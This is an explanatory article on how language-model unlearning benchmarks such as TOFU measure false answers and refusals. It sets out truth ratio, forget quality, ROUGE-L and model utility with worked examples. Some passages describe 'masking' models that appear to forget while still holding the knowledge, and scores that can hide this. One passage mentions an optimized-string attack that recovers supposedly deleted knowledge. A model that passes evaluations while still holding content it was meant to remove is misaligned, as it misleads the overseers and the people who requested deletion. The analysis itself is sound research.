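# How unlearning benchmarks measure false answers and refusals in language models

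## What can go wrong with a model's answers after unlearning

Machine unlearning edits a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen piece of knowledge but keeps the rest. In a large language model, which writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, that knowledge might be a private person's life story, a copyrighted novel or hazardous biology. Some of the demand for unlearning comes from law. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), cites Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand the deletion of their personal data. A developer could comply by removing the documents and retraining the model from scratch, but this is far too expensive for a large model, so developers adjust the finished model instead.

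As a side effect of unlearning, a model may confidently state falsehoods or refuse questions it could still answer. Researchers test for both problems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with rules for scoring the answers.

An unlearning benchmark needs a forget set, which contains questions or texts whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains questions whose answers it should keep. To build the benchmark *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They trained a model on all of them, then tested methods for making it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors, using the questions about the other authors as the retain set. RWKU, another benchmark, uses 200 real public figures whom models already know about from their original training. Its neighbor set covers facts closely related to the forgotten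 person that the model should keep.

The facts a model should forget can be very close to the facts it should keep. For example, *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) requires models to forget the Challenger disaster but still know what year the space shuttle Challenger first flew.

### Four ways to make a model forget

Most methods that change the model itself continue its training for a short while. Training works by pushing down a number called the loss, and for unlearning the loss usually has two parts:

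L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

The second part is computed on the retain set and grows as the model drifts from the correct answers or from the original model's probabilities. The weight λ sets how much that drift counts. Methods differ mostly in the first part, and so in what the model writes in place of the old answer.

Suppression methods lower the probability of the forgotten text. Gradient ascent (GA), the simplest of them, lowers the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true answer. This logarithm has no lower bound, so GA has no natural stopping point, and too much of it wrecks the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) compares the probability with the original model's and eases off once it has fallen far below. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, report that models collapse much more slowly under NPO. Neither loss includes a replacement for the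 old answer, so the model may produce repeated tokens or a fluent but made-up answer.

In refusal tuning, the developer trains the model to replace its answers to forget-set questions with "I don't know" or something similar. The model then tends to refuse those questions, and often others too.

Counterfactual tuning trains a model to replace the original answer with an invented one, so the model gives fluent false answers by design. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with training samples that give Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing or London.

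Feature randomization changes a model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model reads a text. The best-known method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), trains the model so that forget-set text produces activations close to a fixed random vector, while activations for other text stay close to their original values. Afterwards, the model tends to keep answering, but with made-up content in place of the facts it used to give.

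### Falsehoods, refusals and the accuracy score

A confident falsehood is a fluent, specific, wrong answer given with no sign of doubt. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical example. The model had to give the full name of a TOFU author born in Kuwait City on a certain date, and the correct answer was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered Fatima Al-Sabah and repeated the birthplace and date as if to confirm them.

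This harms nobody when the author is invented. Peleg and colleagues ran a similar test on a real person, the singer Britney Spears, with her legal guardianship as the topic to forget. Two of the suppression methods replaced the true answer with false and damaging claims about her. Another produced a jumble of names and dates. Peleg and colleagues conclude that developers cannot defend such methods ethically or legally, because they cannot control the output. The few printed samples cannot show how often this happens, but they do show that making a model forget a sensitive fact about someone can lead it to make a false claim that is worse.

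An unwarranted refusal is a refusal, or an "I don't know", on a question that the model should and still could answer, so declining a forgotten question doesn't count. According to Yuan and colleagues, refusals spread because forgotten and retained questions look much alike, so training that makes "I don't know" more likely after forgotten questions also makes it more likely after retained ones. The usual retain loss maintains the probability of the right answer but does nothing to limit the probability of a refusal. A refusal can therefore become more likely than the right answer even when the right answer's probability barely changes.

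How far refusals spread depends on the method and on the subject. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tests JensUn, a method that trains a model toward the answer "No idea", on 400 questions from the method's own retain training, each in ten wordings. Of the 4,000 answers, 3.4% were refusals and another 0.8% were broken repetitions of refusal words. The rate was 0.5% on space missions but 9.0% on questions close to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. The rates would probably be higher on questions that weren't in the training.

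Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, does not distinguish between the two side effects, refusals and false answers. Suppose a model answers 85 of 100 retained questions correctly before unlearning and 60 after, and the 15 it answered falsely before still get false answers. Its accuracy after unlearning is 60% whether it refuses the 25 questions it used to get right or answers them falsely. If it refuses them, the user receives 75 answers, of which 80% are right. If it answers them falsely, the user receives 100 answers, of which 60% are right, and has no way to tell which ones.

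In experiments by Ye and colleagues on RWKU, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an accuracy of 0.921 on the retained questions before unlearning. NPO reduced it to 0.731 and refusal tuning to 0.741. Ye and colleagues found that the losses from refusal tuning were mainly on question-and-answer items, and attributed them to refusals. NPO doesn't train on refusals, so its losses were presumably of another kind.

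Ye and colleagues consider falsehoods worse than refusals. They argue that a refusing model departs from normal behavior in a fairly controlled way and that some further training on unrelated knowledge can partly correct it, whereas developers spend heavily for even small gains in truthfulness. Yuan and colleagues provide evidence that refusals can be partly corrected. In a test of unlearning facts about real people, they found that ordinary refusal tuning lowered a combined score for neighboring knowledge from 0.6145 to zero. When they replaced the usual retain loss with one that also penalizes refusals on retained questions, the score was 0.5311. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, still fell from 0.51 to 0.34, so the repair was only partial. The claim that falsehoods cost more to repair is plausible, but it rests on argument rather than evidence.

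Four simplified outcomes cover most of what can go wrong, and any instrument can be tried against them.

| Test pattern | On a forgotten question | On a retained question | The forgotten knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating model | fluent false answer | often a fluent false answer | gone |
| Over-refusing model | refusal | often a refusal | gone |
| Masking model | refusal | right answer | still in the model |
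| Collapsed model | gibberish | gibberish | lost with everything else |

The masking model is the hardest to spot, since a user would take it for a complete success. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that a remedy for over-refusal, the improved refusal tuning of Yuan and colleagues, can produce one. After this tuning on hazardous biology, the model declined many of the open questions but kept a high accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same material.

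A model can collapse after unlearning a small amount of data. In *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) used GA on a Llama model with one billion parameters. After the model had unlearned 1% of the authors, TOFU's summary score for kept knowledge was almost unchanged at 0.597. After it had unlearned 5%, the score was 0.000.

Real models mix these patterns. Peleg and colleagues tested a model after RMU training, and it revealed 8% of the Challenger facts when they asked for each fact directly. When they gave it the fact and asked which event it belonged to, it answered correctly 96% of the time. Suppression methods can hide knowledge too. Ren and colleagues describe an attack that recovered 54% of what a model had supposedly forgotten by adding optimized strings to the questions. A model that invents answers may therefore still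 retain the true ones.

### Two standards for a good answer

On a retained question everyone wants the right answer. On a forgotten question, researchers disagree about what a good answer would be.

One group wants the unlearned model to match a retain-only model, which is trained without the forget set. Lizzo and Heck trace this standard to early work on privacy, before large language models, which aimed for a model that nobody could tell apart from one retrained without the deleted records. TOFU makes the comparison possible because its data describes fictitious authors. Maini and colleagues take the same starting model, train it only on the authors to be kept, and treat the result as the gold standard.

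A retain-only model makes things up. When asked about the parents of an author who was not in its training data, one such model answered that the father was a renowned makeup artist and the mother a research scientist. In the TOFU data, the father is a civil engineer and the mother is unemployed. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o review a retain-only model's answers on the forget set, and it judged 74% of them to be hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements. Under the matching standard, an unlearned model that makes things up just as freely still counts as successful. Cai and colleagues accept this in an appendix, where they write that the false answers may come from the earlier training on questions and answers rather than from the unlearning, and that a method succeeds as long as its outputs resemble those of the retain-only model.

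There are good reasons to compare an unlearned model with one trained only on the retained data, even though this standard tolerates false answers. A refusal doesn't show that information has been deleted. Maini and colleagues note that a model may simply abstain whenever a certain name comes up, in which case its answers can't show whether the information is gone. The comparison also avoids blaming unlearning for false answers that the model would have given anyway. Finally, a refusal can itself reveal information. If a model answers questions about 199 obscure authors but declines to discuss the 200th, the user learns that someone wanted that author removed.

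The rival standard, which Gu and colleagues call honest unlearning, requires the model to admit ignorance. They devised metrics for three behaviors they count as dishonest on the forget set: confidently reconstructing the forgotten knowledge, fabricating a substitute for it, and refusing at first but answering when the user rephrases or repeats the question. Counterfactual tuning trains the model to give a substitute answer, so it fails this standard even if the original fact is completely gone.

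One argument against invented answers is that readers can't tell they are false, whereas a reader who sees "I don't know" can look elsewhere. Gu and colleagues give the example of Vioxx, a painkiller that left the market because of severe cardiovascular risks. After RMU training, a model asked about the drug made up a description of it. Yuan and colleagues also consider the person who asked for deletion. False statements about her may circulate, and to correct them she may have to publish the facts she wanted removed from the model. The developer would also find it hard to tell her whether the unlearning caused the falsehoods.

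The matching standard is also hard to apply in practice, because outside experiments like TOFU there is usually no retain-only model to compare against. For example, nobody has a model trained without text about the famous people in RWKU. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, note that the scale of the training data generally rules out full retraining, and that outside auditors often cannot see the data.

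But admitting ignorance goes beyond forgetting. On the evidence above, a model that had never seen the data would invent an answer about three times in four, so this standard requires the unlearned model to behave better than that model would. That seems reasonable for a product people rely on. Meeting the standard does not prove deletion, though, because the masking model also meets it until someone probes further.

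The choice of standard determines which measures count as valid. A model that fabricates answers can get full marks on a test of resemblance to the retain-only model, although Gu and colleagues consider fabrication a clear failure. If the measure is instead the number of refusals on the forget set, the retain-only model itself would lose marks.

### ROUGE-L recall

Many of the published scores depend on a simple measure of word overlap. ROUGE-L recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear, in the same order, in the model's answer:

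ROUGE-L recall = words in the longest common subsequence ÷ words in the reference answer

A common subsequence may have gaps, so extra words between the matching ones don't lower the score. Maini and colleagues use the measure as a stand-in for accuracy because a model can word a correct answer in more than one way.

One retained question in TOFU asks how many novels Yevgeny Grimkov has published. The reference answer is "Yevgeny Grimkov has published nine novels till date." In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, a model wrote the same sentence after unlearning with NPO, but with "five" in place of "nine". This false answer matches seven of the reference answer's eight words, so it scores 7/8, or 0.875. "I don't know" scores 0, and a bare "Nine", which is correct, scores 1/8, or 0.125.

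The false answer scores so high because it repeats the wording of the question, and ROUGE gives the author's name as much weight as the number the user wanted. Any text after the correct answer also leaves the score unchanged. Yuan and colleagues show a model output that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and then repeats "work" over and over. It gets a perfect score of 1 because the reference answer is "Paris".

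On the retain set, ROUGE-L recall drops sharply when a model over-refuses but only slightly when it fabricates. Forget-set scores need even more careful interpretation. Researchers read a low score as a sign of forgetting, but the retain-only model that Yuan and colleagues examined averaged 0.4082 against the true answers, although it had never seen them. A score near zero is therefore lower than real ignorance would produce, and refusals and gibberish both score that low. A masking model gets the best result, close to 0 on the forgotten questions and high on the retained ones. Overlap with the written answer cannot show what the model would have said under other conditions. This is partly why Maini and colleagues added the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities a model gives to wrong and right answers, regardless of what it writes.

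## TOFU's truth ratio on forgotten questions

To compare how much probability a model gives to right and wrong answers, a tester has to know where the model learned the right ones. Maini and colleagues ensured this by asking about invented authors. They gave GPT-4 a set of attributes for each author, such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations, and had it write 4,000 question-answer pairs from them. They set the attributes themselves because, in an early draft of 50 authors with a looser prompt, GPT-4 put most birth years between 1970 and 1980 and often used words like "tides" and "shadows" in the book titles. A model under test may have learned the same patterns from its own training data, and could then guess answers it had never seen.

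Training on the 4,000 pairs teaches a model most of the answers. It raises the average ROUGE-L recall of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, from 0.36 to 0.98. TOFU has three forget sets, which hold 1, 5 and 10% of the pairs (40, 200 and 400 questions). Each forget set has its own retain-only model, trained on the remaining pairs.

### Six fixed answers per question

The model writes nothing during this test. The tester takes six answers prepared in advance and computes the probability that the model gives to each. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks with every extra token. To correct for length, Maini and colleagues take a root:

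length-normalized probability = P(answer | question)^(1 / number of tokens in the answer)

The result is a kind of average probability per token. A ten-token answer with a total probability of about 0.000006 comes out at 0.30.

GPT-4 supplied the six answers. One is a paraphrase of the right answer, and the other five keep the paraphrase's template but get the fact wrong. One question asks what genre the author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The paraphrase of the right answer is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and one of the wrong answers has "Romance" in place of the last two words. The truth ratio is then:

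truth ratio = average length-normalized probability of the five wrong answers ÷ length-normalized probability of the paraphrased right answer

Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because the model was trained on the original wording, which may therefore be more probable than any other phrasing of the same fact. The paraphrase tests whether a model that has lost the exact sentence may still retain the fact.

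Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the paraphrase of the correct answer and an average of 0.15 to the wrong answers. The truth ratio is 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5, so the model still assigns a higher probability to the correct answer. A ratio near 1 means the probabilities are about equal, and a ratio above 1 means the wrong answers are more probable on average.

In practice, a model that doesn't know the answers does not get a truth ratio of exactly 1. In a GitHub issue where users of TOFU's official code compared results, *The implementation of Truth Ratio and Probability is different from the definition*, one user reported an average of 0.759 on the forget set for the small model Phi before it had seen any TOFU data. The average was around 0.5 after training on the data and stayed there after unlearning. These figures come from one user, but they give a rough scale.

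### Two ways of averaging the wrong answers

The formula of Maini and colleagues takes the arithmetic mean of the probabilities of the five wrong answers. *GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the geometric mean, the fifth root of the product of the five probabilities. The discussion on GitHub indicates that the official code also uses the geometric mean, since it averages the logarithms of the probabilities. Published results that rely on this code therefore probably use the geometric mean, even where the paper prints the arithmetic one.

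One participant in the discussion thought that neither mean had a significant advantage, which is true as long as the five wrong answers are about equally probable. If each has a probability of 0.15 and the paraphrase has 0.30, both means give a ratio of 0.5. If the probability of one wrong answer then rises to 0.75 and everything else stays the same, the arithmetic mean rises to 0.27 and its ratio to 0.90, while the geometric mean rises only to 0.21 and its ratio to 0.69. The geometric mean, which the code uses, is therefore less sensitive to a model that gives one particular false answer a high probability.

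The same discussion mentions another step that is missing from the paper's formula. This step replaces a ratio x with the smaller of x and 1/x, so ratios of 2 and 0.5 both count as 0.5. This makes sense if the aim is indifference, because a strong preference in either direction then lowers the score. It also caps each question's score at 1, which probably helps explain why a model with no knowledge of the authors averages about 0.76. Average truth ratios from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same steps.

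### From ratios to forget quality

A retain-only model will favor the right answer to some questions by luck or good guessing, so no single ratio can settle whether a model has forgotten. Forget quality, the benchmark's main score for forgetting, compares all the ratios at once. Maini and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Calculate the truth ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retain-only model.
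2. For each model, work out what share of its ratios lies at or below any given value. This gives two curves that climb from 0 to 1.
3. Find the value at which the two curves are furthest apart, and call the gap D.
4. Turn D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Solving the rejection rule that Maini and colleagues give in an appendix for the p-value yields:

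p = 2 · exp(−2 · D² · nm / (n + m))

Here n and m are the numbers of ratios from the two models. The p-value is the forget quality, and a high value is good. A value below the usual threshold of 0.05 means the unlearned model is still distinguishable from one that never saw the authors.

The 1% split has 40 questions. If, for example, 30 of the unlearned model's ratios and 14 of the retain-only model's are at or below 0.6, and the curves are no further apart at any other value, then D is 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40. The p-value is about 0.003, so the unlearned model fails.

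With 400 questions, the same gap of 0.40 would give a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. The p-value depends so heavily on the number of questions that forget quality on one split can't be inferred from forget quality on another. At the 0.05 threshold, a model can pass with a gap of 0.30 on the 1% split but only about 0.10 on the 10% split, so a pass on the smallest split is weak evidence of unlearning.

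Maini and colleagues chose this test because it responds to any difference between the distributions, whereas the common alternatives compare only means or medians. They also decided against comparing raw probabilities, because two retain-only models that differ only in their random starting point may assign quite different probabilities to the same answer, even though neither was trained on it.

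TOFU checked the test on models whose training data was known. Retain-only models trained on 90, 95 and 99% of the data were hard to tell apart on forgotten questions, with p-values between 0.77 and 0.99. Comparing the model trained on all the data with the 90% retain-only model gave a p-value of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the test easily detected that the full model had learned about the fictitious authors in those questions.

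The original Llama-2-7B, before any training on TOFU, cannot know anything about the benchmark's invented people. Yet its forget quality against the three retain-only models was 0.003, 0.030 and 0.165, so it failed two of the three comparisons at the 0.05 threshold. It had never learned how TOFU's answers are phrased, which is probably enough to shift its truth ratios. Forget quality therefore measures how closely a model resembles a retain-only model, and a model that knows nothing about the invented people can still fail.

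### Why refusals and inventions leave no trace

The truth ratio divides the probability of wrong answers by that of a paraphrased correct answer, so refusals, which lower both by the same factor, leave it unchanged. Suppose a model used to answer every question, and refusal tuning makes it say "I don't know" 999 times in 1,000 but changes nothing else. Every other answer is now a thousandth as likely as before. For a ten-token answer, the length-normalized probability is divided by the tenth root of 1,000, which is about 2. The paraphrase drops from 0.30 to 0.15 and the wrong answers from 0.15 to 0.075, so the ratio is still 0.5.

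The cancellation is exact only if all six answers have the same number of tokens. If the wrong answers had eight tokens each instead of ten, their probabilities would fall by a factor of the eighth root of 1,000, about 2.4, and the ratio would fall to 0.42. With twelve tokens each, the ratio would rise to 0.56. The lengths are usually close because the wrong answers share the paraphrase's template, though "Romance" is shorter than "Historical Fiction". Some of the change in the ratio after refusal tuning may therefore come from answer length rather than knowledge.

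Invented answers also leave the ratio unchanged in most cases. Suppose the model now says that Carmen Montenegro writes science fiction, again 999 times in 1,000, and that science fiction is not among the five wrong answers GPT-4 wrote. The probabilities of all six reference answers fall by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 0.5. An invented answer can raise the ratio only if it matches one of the five wrong answers, and even then the geometric mean dampens the increase. Most invented answers won't match, because there are far more than five ways to be wrong about a person's parents or books.

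A model with a truth ratio of 0.5 may thus give the right answer, refuse or make something up. If the knowledge is gone, the ratio moves to the retain-only level whatever the model writes. Among the four test patterns, the fabricating model and the over-refusing model both pass, and their scores may be identical.

Results from Deng and colleagues fit this argument. They used refusal tuning to remove 10% of the authors from OPT-2.7B, an older open model. ROUGE-L recall on the forgotten questions fell from 0.88 to 0.08, so the model had nearly stopped giving the original answers. Forget quality rose from 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, but both values are clear failures and the difference doesn't matter in practice. The training changed what the model wrote but hardly changed the relative probabilities it assigned to the reference answers.

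### What the truth ratio detects well

The low score was correct in that experiment. Measured by word overlap, the unlearning would have counted as a success, but at least part of the information was still in the model, masked in its answers. Maini and colleagues designed the truth ratio to detect such masking, and it does so better than most of the alternatives.

The best evidence comes from Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a software collection that now includes the maintained version of TOFU's code. They trained 30 small Llama models on the facts in the 10% forget set, presented in varied forms such as biographies and paraphrased questions. They trained another 30 on similar material without those facts. They then scored each of 12 measures on how well it separated the two groups. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge gets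 a higher value than a randomly chosen model without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

The truth ratio, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, reached 0.95, the highest of the 12 measures. The plain probability of the original answer reached 0.82, and ROUGE reached 0.79. The varied training formats matter because a model that learned a fact from a biography never saw TOFU's exact answer sentence, so a measure tied to that sentence can miss what the model knows. The truth ratio can still detect that knowledge because it compares right and wrong versions of the same statement.

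The truth ratio did much worse when Dorna and colleagues tested whether a good score lasts. They took unlearned models with good truth ratios and briefly retrained them on the forget set. If the knowledge were gone, these models should relearn it no faster than a retain-only model learns it for the first time. The test score is the retain-only model's change in truth ratio divided by the unlearned model's change, capped at 1. The score was 0.43, so the unlearned models' truth ratios typically changed more than twice as much. Much of the knowledge was apparently still there, but comparing the six answers had not revealed it. By contrast, compressing the models to 4-bit precision, which can also bring back supposedly deleted knowledge, hardly affected the truth ratio, which scored 0.92 on that test.

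So a truth ratio clearly below the retain-only level is good evidence that the knowledge is still in the model, while a ratio at that level is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone.

### Collapsed models

Maini and colleagues warn that a model that produces random words may give right and wrong answers similar probabilities, and so match the retain-only model and score well on forget quality. But in their own test, a Llama model with random weights scored 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% forget set, about as badly as the model trained on the full dataset. A likely reason is that giving right and wrong answers similar probabilities puts the truth ratio close to 1, while retain-only models, which have learned to write plausible answers about authors, tend to have lower ratios.

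A model that has collapsed during unlearning can either pass or fail the forget-quality test. Deng and colleagues applied LLMU, a suppression method that also trains the model on random completions, to OPT-2.7B. After the model had unlearned 1% of the authors, its ROUGE-L recall was about 0.01 on both forgotten and retained questions, and its summary score for retained knowledge was zero. Its forget quality was 0.165, which passes comfortably. On the 10% split, the same method damaged the model just as badly, but forget quality was 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which fails. Much of the difference may come from the larger number of questions, which makes the test much stricter.

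Maini and colleagues respond that forget quality should not be read alone. They pair it with model utility, which includes a version of the truth ratio for retained questions. A model that writes gibberish everywhere scores very low on model utility, but the measure does not detect a model that breaks down only on the forgotten questions.

### A better score with the same answers

In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found that forget quality can improve greatly while a model keeps reciting what it should have forgotten. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU and then used gradient ascent (GA) to remove 1% of its fictional authors. They report forget quality as the logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is ideal and large negative numbers are bad. It rose from −20.73 before unlearning to −5.03 afterwards.

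The unlearned model still gave at least one original answer word for word, despite appearing to have forgotten a great deal. When asked what the parents of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti did for a living, it replied that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

The choice of reference answers explains this result. The unlearned model assigned the paraphrases probabilities similar to the retain-only model's, but its probabilities for the original sentences were still far higher. The truth ratio reasonably excludes the original wording because training inflates its probability, but this model still retained the answers in that wording. When Cho and colleagues replaced the paraphrases with the original answers, forget quality dropped to −31.05.

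The −20.73 from before unlearning refers to the paraphrases, so the −31.05 does not show that unlearning made matters worse. Cho and colleagues also describe the values as base-10 logarithms, which seems to be a mistake, because with 40 questions per model the test cannot produce a base-10 value below about −23. They may be natural logarithms. In either case, −5.03 is well under the 0.05 threshold, which is −1.3 in base 10 and −3.0 in natural logarithms, so the model never passed the test. The scores could still mislead anyone who ranks methods by how much forget quality improves, as many papers do when no method passes.

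The truth ratio can still miss wording that the model retains if the model no longer favors the paraphrase over the false answers. The paraphrase was meant to fix the opposite problem, which is that word overlap misses knowledge the model retains but words differently. A tester who runs both measures will catch this failure, since a verbatim answer gets a ROUGE-L recall of 1. Adding more reference answers would also help, but Cho and colleagues argue that it cannot be enough, because the same content can come back in a great many forms.

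### FADE: comparing what the models would write

Their alternative does without reference answers. FADE, short for Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence, draws answers from the unlearned model and from the retain-only model, and then checks how probable each model's answers are under the other:

FADE = average of [log p_retain − log p_unlearned] over answers from the retain-only model + average of [log p_unlearned − log p_retain] over answers from the unlearned model

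The first average grows when the unlearned model gives little probability to guesses an ignorant model would make. The second grows when the unlearned model writes text an ignorant model would hardly ever write. The score is 0 for two identical models and has no upper limit.

FADE reflects refusals because it uses answers that the models generate. Suppose the retain-only model says "I don't know" 1% of the time and otherwise guesses, while the unlearned model says it 99% of the time and spreads its few guesses in the same way. FADE is then about 9.0, but the truth ratio, as shown above, might not change at all.

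FADE uses the retain-only model as its ideal, and that model makes things up, so FADE is 0 for an unlearned model that makes up answers in the same proportions. If the unlearned model instead gives one invented answer 99% of the time, and the retain-only model gives that answer 1% of the time, FADE is about 9.0. This is exactly the same value as for the refusing model, so a tester cannot tell from FADE alone which of the two side effects has occurred.

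In one example, Cho and colleagues asked models about the profession of an invented author's father, who was not in the retain-only models' training data. Three retain-only models, trained with different random seeds, gave the answer "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" a probability of between 15 and 41%. A model trained to prefer refusals gave it a probability of roughly one in a billion. One of that model's likely replies was that its understanding did not cover the subject, which the retain-only model would almost never have written. The model trained with GA repeated the word "narratives".

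None of the five methods that Cho and colleagues tested brought FADE near the level they had measured between two retain-only models. FADE got worse as unlearning went on under GA and a variant that also trains on retained data. Under negative preference optimization (NPO) and refusal training, it often leveled off far from the target. Another suppression method, inverted hinge loss, came close to ideal forget quality on the 10% split and preserved model utility. But the resulting model's most likely answer to the question about the father was the word "the", over and over. Neither of TOFU's main scores revealed this collapse, which was limited to forgotten questions.

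However, FADE is a poor guide to how often a model gives abnormal answers. On the question about the father, the differences in log-probability exceed a thousand after GA but only reach the tens after refusal training. A few collapsed answers can therefore outweigh many refusals in the average. Somebody still has to read the samples to learn whether a high value comes from gibberish, refusals or unusual guesses.

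Cho and colleagues' measure also takes a lot of computation. They draw 100 answers per question from each model, which makes 80,000 answers on the 10% split, and both models must score every one. The truth ratio needs no generation and only 2,400 scored answers per model. Even two perfect models will not score exactly 0 on Cho and colleagues' measure, so they also trained retain-only models with three different seeds to find out what value counts as good.

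Forget quality also requires a retain-only model, but only for its truth ratios, which a tester can store and reuse. TOFU's maintainers publish such results on GitHub, but they warn that randomness in the software makes results for Llama-2 hard to reproduce, and they encourage users to produce their own. FADE cannot use stored results because it has to run the retain-only model on every new answer that an unlearned model writes. Without a retain-only model, a tester cannot calculate FADE or forget quality. The tester can still calculate the truth ratio, but cannot tell how high it should be.

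## TOFU's questions on retained authors, real authors and world facts

Model utility, TOFU's other main score, does not require a retain-only model because it covers only questions the model should still answer correctly. Maini and colleagues take these questions from three sets that are less and less related to the forgotten authors.

### Three sets at increasing distance

The retain set is closest to the forgotten material because it covers the other invented authors, whom the model learned about in the same training run. The real-authors set is also about writers, but the model learned about them in its original training. The world-facts set covers general knowledge, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025), which tests an unlearning method on TOFU, lists 400 retain-set questions, 100 on real authors and 117 on world facts.

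Maini and colleagues expected unlearning to do less damage to knowledge further from the forgotten authors, and one of their experiments shows this pattern. They made Llama-2-7B forget 5% of the authors with gradient difference, which is gradient ascent (GA) plus a retain loss. ROUGE-L recall fell sharply on the retain set, fell less on real authors, and barely moved on world facts. They attribute the spread of damage to entanglement, meaning that a model doesn't store each fact separately, so a change aimed at one author disturbs others. They warn that unlearning biographies can make a model answer questions about Barack Obama's life incorrectly.

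Most methods also use the retain set for the retain loss, so a good score on it may show only that this training worked. Yuan and colleagues ran into this problem when they used their improved refusal tuning, which also penalizes refusals on retained questions, to delete 10% of the authors at a time, nine times in a row. Performance on real authors and world facts dropped in the last few rounds, and overall utility ended near zero. Testing only on the retain set would have missed this damage, because ROUGE there stayed stable throughout. Most of the late damage went away when Yuan and colleagues added unrelated instructions and answers to the shrinking retain data.

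### Three scores on each set

The first score is ROUGE-L recall, which is computed from the text the model writes. Reference answers in the retain set are whole sentences, so a false answer can still match most of the words, as in the example of Yevgeny Grimkov's novels. The reference answers for real authors and world facts are very short, often a single word. Answering "Rome" instead of "Paris" scores 0, so ROUGE is close to accuracy on these two sets.

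The second score is the probability of the right answer. On the retain set, this is the length-normalized probability of the reference sentence. On the other two sets, Maini and colleagues treat each question as multiple choice and divide the right answer's probability by the total for all the listed choices:

relative probability = P(right answer | question) ÷ sum of P(choice | question) over all choices

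(A table in their paper prints the retain-set formula for all three sets, but their text gives the relative form, and Yuan and colleagues use it too.)

The third score turns the truth ratio R around, so that a higher value is better, and cuts it off at zero:

truth score = max(0, 1 − R)

A ratio of 0.5 gives a truth score of 0.5. Ratios of 1.05 and 20 both give 0, although the model favors the wrong answers only slightly at 1.05 and overwhelmingly at 20. Suppose one model has a ratio of 0.2 on half the questions and 1.05 on the rest, while another has 0.2 on half and 20 on the rest. Both have an average truth score of 0.4, even though the second is far more likely to state falsehoods with confidence. The cutoff keeps the score between 0 and 1, but it prevents testers from using the score to tell confusion from firm false belief.

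The tester computes the probability and truth scores from supplied answers rather than from text the model writes, so an over-refusing model should do badly mainly on ROUGE. On real authors and world facts, refusals barely change the relative probability, for the same reason that they barely change the truth ratio.

The retain-set probability is not relative, but it can also stay fairly high when a model refuses. In the earlier example of a model that refuses 999 times in 1,000, the length-normalized probability of a ten-token answer only halved. Yuan and colleagues give a different formula, the plain average of the token probabilities. If refusals lower only the first token's probability, from nearly 1 to 0.001, and the other nine stay near 1, this average is still 0.90. Under both formulas, the score makes the model look fairly likely to answer, although it refuses almost every time.

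A model that fabricates answers may do badly on all three scores. If it has lost the right answer, that answer becomes less probable, and wrong alternatives may become more probable than it. But a model can also invent answers while the relative probabilities of the answers supplied by the benchmark stay the same. It then resembles an over-refusing model on at least six of the nine scores.

### Nine scores in one number

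Three scores on three sets make nine numbers, and model utility is their harmonic mean:

model utility = 9 ÷ (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₉)

Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because an ordinary average can stay high even when one of the nine scores is very low. If all nine scores are 0.6, utility is 0.6. If refusals cut the three ROUGE scores to 0.1 and leave the other six at 0.6, the sum of reciprocals is 3/0.1 + 6/0.6 = 40, and utility is 9/40 = 0.225. If fabrication cuts the ROUGE scores to 0.1 and the other six to 0.4, the sum is 30 + 15 = 45, and utility is 9/45 = 0.20.

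The two results are close because the three lowest scores dominate the sum. Reducing six scores by a third lowers the result by only another 0.025. The fabricating model can even score higher than the refusing one, because false sentences about retained authors often keep a high ROUGE score. If that one score stays at 0.6, the fabricating model gets 0.245.

After unlearning 10% of the authors, two of Yuan and colleagues' models tied at a utility of 0. One was trained with GA and the other with a form of refusal tuning, both with an added retain loss that keeps the model close to its original probabilities. Their separate scores differed greatly. On the retain set, the probability of the right answer was 0.00 after GA and 0.48 after refusal tuning. Yuan and colleagues also measured the variety of tokens in each output, from 0 for a single repeated token to 1 for no repeats. It was 0.00 after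 GA and 1.00 after refusal tuning, as one would expect of gibberish and of short, well-formed refusals.

### Refusal tuning

Maini and colleagues tested refusal tuning with 100 stock phrases such as "I'm not certain about that." They plot the results without listing the separate scores. On the larger forget sets, utility dropped steeply at first and then partly recovered, while forget quality got worse again.

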